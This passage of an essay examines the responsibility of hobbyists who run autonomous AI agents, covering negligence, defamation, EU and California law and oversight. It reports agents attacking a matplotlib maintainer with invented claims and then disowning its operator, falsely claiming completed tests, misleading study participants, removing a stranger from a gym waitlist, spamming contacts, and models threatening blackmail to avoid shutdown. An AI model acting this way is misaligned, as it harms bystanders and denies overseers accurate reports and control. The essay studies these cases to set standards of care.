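The case for benefit is stronger when an operator shows defenders a weakness they didn't know about, as Max Weiss did with the Medicaid comments. Reddit already knows that its users can mistake a bot for a human, so an operator who shows this again teaches it nothing new. The operator also has to make sure that someone who can fix the weakness learns about it.

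### Do hobbyists find faults early?

Amateurs find things that companies miss or don't announce. In 2026 volunteers in a Discord group called Swarmchasers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most finds were a handful of posts and that outsiders hadn't confirmed many of them. The finds are still the kind of early warning that hobbyists promise, and the volunteers made them by reading public pages instead of releasing their own agents.

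People who report flaws in curl work in a similar way. They can test a copy of the code on their own computers, so the maintainers only have to deal with the report. An operator looking for faults in an agent can likewise do most of the searching in private and then tell its developers what went wrong.

### When nobody keeps a record

Many hobbyists keep few records and publish nothing. They may still learn something useful to themselves, such as how to write clearer instructions. But nobody else can check it or build on it, and the strangers whose time the experiment took up don't benefit.

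Keeping records matters more than publishing a paper. The Zurich team never published its results, but Jaidka and Ahmed could study the experiment because the moderators had preserved the comments. Willison used the Village's public logs to find out within a day how an agent had got Pike's email address, and Sage has since opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers. If a hobbyist who kept no logs had run the agent, Pike would have been just as annoyed by the email, and nobody would have learned how the agent got his address.

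Good records don't help if an experiment was never able to answer its question. In September 2025 the Village's agents had to design and run a study on people, and they recruited 39 participants. The staff had to step in to keep the agents from misleading people about payment and ethics board approval. The agents then discovered that they had never set up the different conditions they meant to compare, so they couldn't use the participants' answers to learn what they wanted to know.

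An operator also can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. During another Village project, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests of its abilities. Tekofsky reports that it had done only a fraction of them, but the claim appears as fact in the model-written summary on AI Digest's timeline. Sage could discover the error because it had the transcripts.

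## The operator's responsibility for an agent's actions

In February 2026 the agent MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. Its operator later said they had not asked for the attack, had not read it before publication and did not know why the agent had written it. If that is true, nobody meant any harm, which makes it less obvious what the operator did wrong.

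### MJ Rathbun and matplotlib

The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific open-source software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had also told it to blog often about its work and to set its own reminders for checking GitHub.

On 10 February the agent proposed a small change to matplotlib, replacing one function with a faster equivalent in three files. Its benchmarks showed a 36% speedup, according to Longterm Wiki. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was for human newcomers. He had found the possible speedup himself, and had spent longer writing it up for a beginner than it would have taken to make the change. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to justify merging the change from anyone.

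The agent answered with a blog post of about 1,100 words, which Shambaugh (2026) describes and quotes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had gone through his past contributions to portray him as a hypocrite, looked up personal information about him, and stated invented details as fact. It accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his "little fiefdom", and wrote, "It's insecurity, plain and simple." In a second post it listed what it had learned, including that research into a contributor's history "is weaponizable".

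GitHub's records show the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. It posted an apology later in the same stretch, but the attack stayed up. It kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about the experience. Shambaugh asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs.

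About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, and had to withdraw the article. He told the operator that the affair had "completely upended my life", although he didn't expect lasting damage.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. Their messages to it were five to ten words long. When it told them about a comment on its code, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to its attack, they wrote "you should act more professional". Their apology to Shambaugh,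 as The Decoder quotes it, began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". They did not explain why they had left the agent running for those six days. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

### A mild personality file

The operator also published the agent's personality file, which opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". The file instructs the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech and, if it is right, not to stand down or let anyone bully it. It also prohibits being an asshole or leaking private information, and adds that "everything else is fair game".

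People who want a commercial model to misbehave usually have to trick it, for example with layers of role-play or strings of odd characters. Shambaugh found nothing like that in the file. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things* called it "a very tame configuration", with no line telling the agent to be malicious. Many hobbyists must have similar files, since OpenClaw's default already told agents to have opinions, to be resourceful before asking for help, and to update the file as they learned who they were. Operators therefore can't assume that leaving out an instruction like "attack people who reject your code" is enough to prevent such attacks.

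The file is mild but lopsided. Almost all of its instructions about conflict encourage the agent to push back, and none cover the ordinary case where someone who is entitled to refuse says no. An agent that mistakes a refusal for bullying can attack the person who refused while still following most of its instructions.

The operator may not have written all of the file. They said it had evolved, and they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech had appeared or changed. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others read like a model's prose.

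### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or knowingly approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent.

His evidence for the first possibility is that the agent already had a blog and the means to publish on it, and that it produced long, researched posts, with obvious errors, faster than a person could have written them. Its prose also looks nothing like the operator's. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll, and the attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests nobody was monitoring the blog. The 75% includes both the case where the operator wrote a combative file and the case where the agent made it combative through its own edits.

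Several points favour the view that the operator directed the agent. The operator is anonymous, so nobody can check their story, and the only logs are GitHub's. They could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and they waited six days to speak. Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thinks this was more likely an opportunist. For the last 5%, he notes that no agent was known to have done this before and cites Li's estimate of human involvement on Moltbook, which is too rough to add much.

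Much of the evidence for Shambaugh's 75% case, that the agent acted on its own, only rules out his 5% case, that no agent was involved. Fifty-nine hours of regular activity show that a program was running, but the operator could have sent it an instruction in seconds. Willison noted at the time that it is trivial to prompt an agent into such behaviour while keeping full control. Shambaugh accepts, in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time. The choice between the 75% case and the 20% case, that the operator directed it, therefore rests mainly on the operator's denial and lack of an obvious motive. The denial actually reads "I did tell it what to say", almost certainly a slip for "did not". Shambaugh looked closely at the evidence, and his odds are a reasonable guess.

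### Intention, foresight, negligence and failure to intervene

If the operator ordered the attack, they are responsible for it in the same way as someone who writes an attack by hand. The other possibility takes more working out, because people can be at fault for a harm in several ways:

- They intend it if they aim at it, or choose it as a means to something else. An operator who told the agent to shame Shambaugh into accepting the code would have intended the attack.
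- They foresee it if they expect that it will or may happen, without wanting it. An operator who thought "this thing will probably insult somebody" and ran it anyway would have foreseen the harm.
- They are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would in their position. They need not have thought about the risk at all, as long as a reasonable person would have.
- They fail to intervene if they know the harm is happening, could stop it at little cost, and don't.

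The last of these is about what someone does after the harm has begun. An operator who was not at fault when the agent published its post on Wednesday could be at fault by Thursday for leaving it up.

### The argument for the operator's responsibility

On the operator's own account of events, the argument runs like this:

1. The operator released something that could publish claims about real people.
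2. Harm of this general kind was foreseeable.
3. Cheap precautions would have made it much less likely.
4. Once it had happened, the operator could have stopped the agent and removed the post.
5. So the operator is responsible for the harm, even if they never intended it.

The first three premises support a charge of negligence, and the fourth a charge of failing to intervene.

The operator told the agent to blog, which supports the first premise. If the agent added "Don't stand down" to its own file, the operator may have released a milder agent than the one that later attacked Shambaugh. That is a weak excuse, because OpenClaw agents are meant to edit themselves and an operator who releases one should expect it to change. The operator can also check for changes by reading the file, which takes a minute.

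The second premise is more doubtful. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models in its tests threatened to expose an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down, but it called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. A hobbyist could reasonably have failed to predict that an agent would research a maintainer and attack their character.

Negligence depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the details. Someone who texts while driving doesn't need to know which cyclist they will hit. A week before the attack, Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) described how an agent had bombarded the software engineer Chris Boyd and his wife with messages and spammed other contacts. The AI Village's agents had already emailed false claims to charities. The Rathbun agent was supposed to blog about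 its dealings on GitHub, which meant writing about the people there, and its file called for strong opinions. It was fairly likely to publish something false or hurtful about one of them eventually.

This operator is slightly less to blame because the file was mild and reading it would have raised few concerns. Anyone who has released a similar agent since then doesn't have that excuse, because the case is now well known. If agents really are impossible to predict, operators have even more reason to read what their agents write before other people do.

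The cost of a precaution matters too. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947, under which a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that checking a draft takes five minutes and an attack like this one takes up 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, of its target's time. Checking every draft then saves time overall if more than one in 1,200 would be such an attack. Nobody knows the real rate, but it would be rash to assume that it's lower than that for an untested agent writing about strangers.

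The operator's own account further strengthens the third premise. The operator wanted the blog so that they could read what the agent was doing instead of getting messages from it, and a private page would have done that just as well. The agent was also already bringing them comments from maintainers, a precaution that took no extra effort, until the operator told it not to ask.

In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent disputed the fourth premise, arguing that a boss can discipline or dismiss an employee, whereas an operator can only add a note to an agent's instructions. But an operator can also switch the agent off, take away its account or delete the post. The agent added that a boss who says "don't do that again" after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, which seems backwards. It also claimed that it had deployed itself, so the comment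 is not reliable evidence of what the operator was doing.

The agent told the operator about the reaction to the attack, and the operator replied with one remark about its tone. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in the social experiment to end it. Whatever the reason, leaving the post up was the operator's clearest failure. They should have taken it down once they knew about it, whether or not they could have predicted the attack.

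### Sharing the blame with companies

The model provider and the maker of the software also contributed. Shambaugh points out that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if asked through their websites, yet whichever model was behind this agent wrote it. OpenClaw's default file encouraged opinions and self-editing.

It doesn't follow that the operator is less to blame. If two careless drivers collide and hit a pedestrian, neither is excused by the other's carelessness. Each provider saw text passing through its model, but only the operator could easily see the personality file, the blog and the complaints together. This operator had also made the providers' job harder by splitting the agent's work between them.

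The companies might bear most of the responsibility in one situation, where an update to the model or the software makes a well-supervised agent abusive overnight. The operator could hardly have prevented the first abusive post, but after seeing it they would be responsible for a second.

### Can nobody be responsible?

Some people think autonomous agents leave a gap in responsibility. *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money", after which the agent commits insider trading or attacks a competitor's computers. The post concludes that this is a crime for which no one is responsible, because the user did not intend it.

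This may be right about some criminal charges, since many crimes require intent. But a lack of intent rules out only those crimes, and a person can be negligent without choosing the harm. When a lorry crashes because its brakes were neglected, people still ask who should have checked them, even though nobody chose the crash.

The operator also chose to make the agent autonomous. They could have reviewed its posts but decided not to, because that was less work. It would be strange if giving up control of something dangerous also removed responsibility for it. A gap in responsibility remains when the operator took proper care but a stranger hijacked the agent or it did something nobody could have expected. Some of those harms will be accidents, as some harms without AI are.

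### Animals, employees and defective products

Courts have long dealt with harm from things that act without their owner's direct control. Rules differ between countries and American states, but three broad models from existing law could apply to an agent.

| Model | Who usually pays | Must they have been careless? | Result in the Rathbun case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | The keeper | Often not, if they knew that the animal was dangerous | The operator pays at least for what happened after they learned of the attack |
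| Employees | The employer | No, if the employee was doing the job | The operator pays, since blogging was part of the job |
| Defective products | The manufacturer | Often not, if a defect caused the injury | The software maker or model provider might pay, but usually not for a damaged reputation |

The comparison with animals captures how unpredictable agents are and explains why the operator's position changed once they knew about the attack. Someone who knows their dog has bitten a visitor can't let it run loose for the next six days. The comparison fits the first attack less well, because the usual test is based on what the particular animal has done before, and this agent had no known record of attacks.

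Treating an agent as an employee is the harshest approach for operators, who would have to pay for harm it causes even if they had been careful. Businesses can bear this liability because they profit from their employees' work and can insure against mistakes, but a hobbyist often has neither profit nor insurance. Unlike an agent, an employee is also a person with their own duty to behave, so an injured stranger can sue them as well.

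Product law focuses on the companies. In Australia, according to the lawyers Morrissey, Mellifont and Maxwell, courts may hold AI developers liable for design errors, but standard vendor terms often try to shift the risk to the end user. Those terms determine whether the company or its customer bears the cost, but they shouldn't limit what someone like Shambaugh can claim, because he never accepted them.

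For hobbyists, an ordinary negligence standard seems fairer than any of these. It protects bystanders from carelessness without making an operator pay for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented.

### The law on negligence and defamation in 2026

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't argue in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, has applied since 1 January 2026 to civil cases over harm that AI is alleged to have caused, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The word "used" is broad enough to cover a hobbyist.

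This doesn't make operators automatically liable. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, point to other people's share of the fault. The person suing must also establish a claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cites one possible basis, the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care". A Californian operator in Rathbun's position could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but not that the agent was responsible instead.

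Other places may reach a similar result without a new statute. The Australian law professor Jeannie Paterson argues that whoever deploys an agent can be liable for foreseeable harm, even if unintended, according to AInauten's *AI agents aren't legally responsible for any harm that they cause*.

Defamation law is less settled, and the main cases are against Google. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck go ahead with a claim that Google's chatbot Bard had spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. She said the dispute opened "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal, 2026), but didn't decide whether Google had defamed anyone. According to the Delaware Superior Court's opinion, Starbuck had alerted Google to the false statements and asked it to correct them, and an employee had contacted him the same day. Google, like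 the Rathbun operator, therefore can't easily say that it didn't know.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 because its AI Overview, the summary above the search results, had wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Customers cancelled contracts, and Wolf River wants more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota courts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

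A German court has gone further, though only in a preliminary ruling. Belanger (2026), in *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says*, reported that two publishers had found that Google's AI Overviews wrongly linked them to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and held that a warning to check the answers did not protect the company, according to ASIS International. Google said it would appeal. If other courts take the same view, a disclaimer on an agent's blog such as "this is an AI and may make mistakes" won't protect the operator from liability.

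Under American libel law, liability depends on whether the publisher was negligent or, for public figures, reckless about the truth. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* explains why this standard is hard to apply to AI, which produces text by statistical prediction rather than by deciding what to say. It is easier to apply to a hobbyist's agent, because a court can look at what the operator did. For example, telling an agent to blog about people and never reading the posts looks careless.

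Shambaugh might still lose a defamation suit. A court would probably treat the claims that he was insecure and protecting a fiefdom as opinion, which American law protects, so his case would rest on the invented details. He would also need to know whom to sue. But the operator could owe him an apology and a correction for a cruel post even if it wasn't defamatory.

### The cancelled gym booking

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a smaller case that tests the same argument. A man it called Andrew was using OpenClaw to book his gym classes, and the agent found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked the agent about moving up. It used a flaw in the booking system to remove the person at the top of the list, describing this as a test, and told Andrew that he was now third. When he asked it to undo this,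 it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back," according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

The story rests on Andrew's word and his screenshots. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, still responded with a public warning the day after the report.

Accounts differ on what Andrew asked the agent. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage from ABC in which he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top of the list. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to do it. If he only asked whether it was possible, the agent acted without instruction. If he requested the move, he was asking to jump ahead of three people, although he probably didn't expect any of them to lose their place altogether.

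Either way, he had a warning that the Rathbun operator lacked. The agent had just told him that it had got round the gym's booking limit, so he could have foreseen that it would break another rule to move him up the list. Schneier, who gives talks about AI systems that carry out requests in ways nobody wanted, had been using this sort of example as a hypothetical.

Andrew did much better afterwards. He tried to reverse the cancellation at once, and later had the agent email the software company about the flaw. But he couldn't restore the other person's place himself, and he should also have told the gym, whose staff could. By contrast, Rathbun's operator could have deleted the blog post at any time. When an agent can do something to someone else that its operator can't undo, stopping it promptly is not enough, and the action also needs a person's approval beforehand.

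The booking company was at fault for leaving the flaw open. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that any similar software could have done this and that the newest models from leading companies would usually refuse. Such refusals may reduce the risk, but Andrew was reportedly using Claude, which is made by one of those companies. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a human approve their actions, particularly where other users are involved.

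### Do people notice when an agent goes too far?

Requiring approval helps only if the person asked refuses when they should. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. Yan had no access to an ethics committee, so the study had no formal review, but Yan obtained informed consent and used a simulation that couldn't affect anyone's real accounts.

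Each participant supervised an assistant through a made-up day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the participant's assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass, reading private messages, or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

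| Permission setting | Average number of prompts | Total time spent | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| A model screens first | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| The user's standing rules | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The standing rules blocked the least overreach, even though people had written them for themselves. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model screening, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

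The rules participants chose explain part of this. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision, and then usually approved the agent's requests. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without interfering with any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

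It isn't clear why people in the third group approved more when asked. Yan recruited more than half of that group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable. Nothing real was at stake, which may have made people careless. But even people who saw every action let 40% of the overreach through, and a fifth of them approved the public post about travelling. Approval catches a lot of overreach, but an operator who relies on it will miss some that a flat prohibition would have stopped.

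### A standard of care for hobbyists

A reasonable standard should require only precautions that one person can take at home, and should be strictest where an agent can hurt someone. Those precautions could be drawn from the cases above.

An operator should read the full text of anything that names or clearly describes a real person before the agent publishes it, and should review any action that takes something away from someone else, such as a place in a queue, before it happens. Ordinary replies about code or gardening can go out unread if people expect an agent to answer them. Instructions alone won't enforce this. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails and didn't stop when she told it to. It is safer to let the agent save drafts while the operator keeps the password for publishing them. Some things, such as posts about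 a person's character or private life, are better banned altogether than left for an operator to decide on when tired.

The number of messages an agent can send also needs a limit outside the agent's control. A cap of twenty a day would have spared Boyd and his wife most of the 500 messages they received. It also keeps the number of drafts low enough for the operator to read them.

Logs should include dated copies of the personality file, kept where the agent can't alter them. The Rathbun operator could have used such copies to show who wrote "Don't stand down" and when. Without them, neither Shambaugh nor the operator can tell whether the agent drifted or was set up badly. A record of the operator's messages would also help an honest operator show that they never ordered an attack.

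It is easy to put a contact address on the agent's profile, but someone has to check it for messages every day. Shambaugh had to appeal publicly to all OpenClaw users because he had no other way to reach the operator responsible.

When a complaint arrives, the operator should stop the agent before investigating. They should switch it off or revoke its access, since a message telling it to change its behaviour may not work. They should also take down the harmful post, tell the person concerned and correct whatever they can. An operator who will be away for a week and unable to do this should switch the agent off before leaving.

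An operator could do all of this and their agent could still hurt someone. The operator wouldn't have been negligent, but they would still be the person best placed to repair the harm.

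## Who can oversee a private individual

An operator who ought to label an agent, ask permission or take down a cruel post might not do so. Other people then have to rely on oversight, which consists of four powers: to review the plan before an experiment starts, to watch what happens, to stop it, and afterwards to punish the person responsible or make them repair the damage.

| Overseer | University study | Hobbyist's agent |
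|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Reviews the plan; American committees can also stop the study | Nothing, unless the operator asks for advice |
| Journals and funders | Funders review the plan and can withdraw money; journals can refuse or retract the paper | Nothing, since there is usually no grant or paper |
| Community | Watches its own pages, removes posts, bans accounts, and can complain to the university | Watches, removes and bans, but often has nobody to complain to |
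| Platform | Watches and suspends accounts, and can threaten the university with legal action | Watches and suspends, but the operator can open another account |
| Model provider | Can scan the text, refuse requests and close the account | The same, unless the operator switches provider or runs a model at home |
| Maker of the agent software | Sets defaults, which the researchers can change | Sets defaults, which the operator can change |
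| Courts and regulators | Can order a stop, impose a fine or award damages | The same, once somebody has found the operator |

Hobbyists' agent experiments are almost never reviewed before they start. Wikipedia's approval process for bots is a rare exception, and TomWikiAssist's operator skipped it. Punishing an operator or getting damage repaired afterward depends on knowing whom to contact. The remaining oversight consists of monitoring agents and stopping them, and volunteer moderators do most of that work.

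### Do institutions do better?

Universities look much better supervised in the table, but this has not always helped the people they experiment on. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that the Zurich study had gone through ethics review and that the researchers had registered their plan in advance. The same was true of a later, milder study that used automated accounts on Reddit. Condom-Tibau and colleagues see a "growing mismatch" between such experiments and the bodies that review them. A committee mainly considers research ethics, but a study may also break a platform's contract, privacy law or new AI laws. They call for broader oversight covering all of these, but don't say who should provide it.

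They also describe an experiment that would need less oversight. It would run on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build apps for it. Consenting volunteers would use a modified app that would appear to share any misinformation they tried to pass on, without actually sharing it. Nobody outside the study would see their new posts either. This protects bystanders without anyone having to supervise the volunteers, but it takes a lot of programming and makes the setting less realistic.

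Paying for a review doesn't guarantee a good one. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office made up a medical company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens. Two commercial review boards rejected the fake study as dangerous, but a third, Coast IRB, approved it.

AI laboratories and governments have also affected strangers. In *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, Lacsina reported that agents had used a volunteer-run German wiki as a message board. Researchers believed the agents came from OpenAI, which had not confirmed this by 4 September 2026. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) reported that a UK government evaluation of an AI model in July 2026 reached software developers who had nothing to do with it.

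These cases don't show that institutions do worse than hobbyists. Journalists can name the university when an institutional study goes wrong, but many hobbyists' failures are never traced to anyone. The news also doesn't cover studies that ethics committees stopped before they began, so the committees' successes are hard to see.

Institutions seem to be better at dealing with the aftermath, in large part because people know where to send a complaint. Zurich formally warned the study's leader, the Princeton team stopped its emails and apologised, and the Minnesota researchers withdrew their paper. By contrast, the operator of thegentlemetre, the Reddit account that claimed to have been suicidal, seems never to have come forward.

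### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has some of the broadest rules on telling people that they are dealing with an AI, but it largely exempts hobbyists. These rules, in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed only some of them, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks to what they generate.

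Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and, under its own name, offers it to others or puts it into use, while a deployer uses a system. Providers must make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI. Deployers must label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest, but individuals have no deployer duties when their use is purely personal and non-professional.

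The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exemption broadly. Posting in public doesn't end it, because the examples of exempt use include a private person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. According to heise's *AI Transparency*, a draft from May required a label on privately made content that could influence political opinion once somebody distributed it on social platforms, but the final example has no such condition.

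A hobbyist whose agent gives gardening advice on a forum therefore has no duties as a deployer. An operator who regularly earns money from videos about the agent probably has those duties, because the guidelines treat regular economic benefit as professional activity.

Providers have much heavier duties under the guidelines. They must design agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will meet people, it must instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. Agents must also disclose what they are when someone asks. Commenting on the draft, Conventus Law noted that the Act never uses the word "agent". The guidelines aren't binding, and a court might well find that Article 50 doesn't require an agent to name the person behind it.

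It is also unclear who the provider of an OpenClaw agent is. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but not to components that are not AI systems themselves. OpenClaw needs a model from elsewhere, so its makers could argue that it is only a component. The company supplying the model could reply that Article 50 covers systems, not models.

A hobbyist who builds an agent might count as its provider. The personal-use exemption covers only deployers' duties, and the definition of a provider includes individuals who build a system and put it into service under their own name. On that reading, someone who programs an agent at home would have to make it identify itself, but someone who only downloads the same agent would not. The guidelines' examples of providers are companies and other organisations, so regulators may never apply the rule this way.

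The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. In the guidelines' example, researchers testing whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in conversation don't have to disclose the AI. Research ethics and data protection law still apply, but a covert university study and a covert hobby project could both fall outside Article 50, each under a different exemption.

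National authorities enforce most of these rules and can fine offenders up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. This gives them leverage over companies that sell agents, which they could use to change the default settings hobbyists start with.

### Data protection after a public post

People exempt from the AI Act are still subject to other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also exempts "purely personal or household activity", but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this exemption much more narrowly.

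The leading case, from 2003, concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put up web pages about her fellow parish workers. The court held that the household exemption in the law at that time didn't cover pages that an indefinite number of people could read. In 2019 it reasoned the same way about a man who had filmed police officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. The GDPR's preamble mentions social networking as a possible household activity, but this probably protects a message to friends and not a post that anyone can open.

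A private person who publishes a deepfake of a neighbour may be exempt from labelling it under the AI Act and still have to comply with the GDPR. The same goes for an agent's blog post about a named programmer. An operator in the EU would need a lawful ground for publishing the post, would have to correct errors, and might have to delete it on request. They could argue that the post was journalism, for which EU countries must provide exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2019 that an amateur's video might qualify, but the argument would be harder to make for an attack that nobody read before publication.

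The agent's private records are a harder case. Keeping one's own correspondence is an ordinary household activity, but compiling a log to study strangers on a public forum is less clearly one, even if only the operator can read it. Guesses about people's politics or ethnicity carry the most risk. The GDPR gives such information special protection, and the court ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveals the information indirectly. A hobbyist who copied the Zurich team's profiling would have trouble justifying it.

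Under the GDPR, anyone can complain to a data protection authority for free, and the authority can order deletion or impose a fine. For most bystanders, this is more useful than a lawsuit. But the authority still has to identify the operator, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a private person in the United States.

### California's bot law

A California law passed in 2018 and in effect since July 2019 makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in the state into thinking it is human, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

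Few of the agents that have bothered strangers would break this law. MJ Rathbun was trying to get its code accepted, TomWikiAssist wrote encyclopedia articles, and the AI Village's thank-you notes were labelled. The Zurich accounts argued about politics, but changing someone's opinion on immigration is different from influencing a vote in an election. The law covers any public website or app, whatever its size, so an agent on a small gardening forum could break it by posing as a human gardener to sell fertiliser.

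The law covers only sales and votes, partly because the US Constitution protects anonymous speech and a ban on all undisclosed bots could also restrict satire and art. Lawmakers have still considered a broader rule. AB 410, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed requiring bots to identify themselves when they first contact someone and to answer truthfully when asked what they are. That would suit hobbyists' agents much better because it would apply whatever the operator's purpose.

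A separate California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable user would take the chatbot for a human. It is aimed at services that offer an artificial friend or partner, so it probably doesn't apply to an agent that debates or edits.

### When a platform has forbidden agents

Platforms can also use anti-hacking laws. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, penalises people who access a computer "without authorization". A site owner can sue under it, but usually must show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the most important test so far of how this law applies to AI agents.

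Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Perplexity declined to make the assistant send an identifying line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, because it thought Amazon's refusal mattered even if customers had let the assistant into their accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out this history.

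The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on 4 August. The statute applies to whoever accesses a computer. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges held that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, with Perplexity's help, because the assistant "is a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

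Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software industry association supported the request, saying the ruling made it very uncertain when a company that runs an agent tool is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, which defend free speech and civil liberties, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling concerns only the temporary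 order, so the case continues.

The same reasoning could make hobbyists responsible for what their agents do. If the agent is a tool and the software company isn't the one using it, the user is. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users, and he sees no easy answer. Site owners need some way to keep out hostile software, but people shouldn't risk a lawsuit because they failed to research the terms of every site they visit.

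An operator's legal risk probably depends on how clearly the site has refused access. Breaking general terms of service alone is unlikely to count as hacking, and the Ninth Circuit has doubted that the law covers pages open to everyone. Continuing after a direct refusal is more serious. In 2016 the same court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that collected people's Facebook data with their permission, because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The August ruling distinguished that case without overturning it. A hobbyist who gets around a ban by opening a new account and changing internet address therefore faces more legal risk than one who breaks site rules without having read them.

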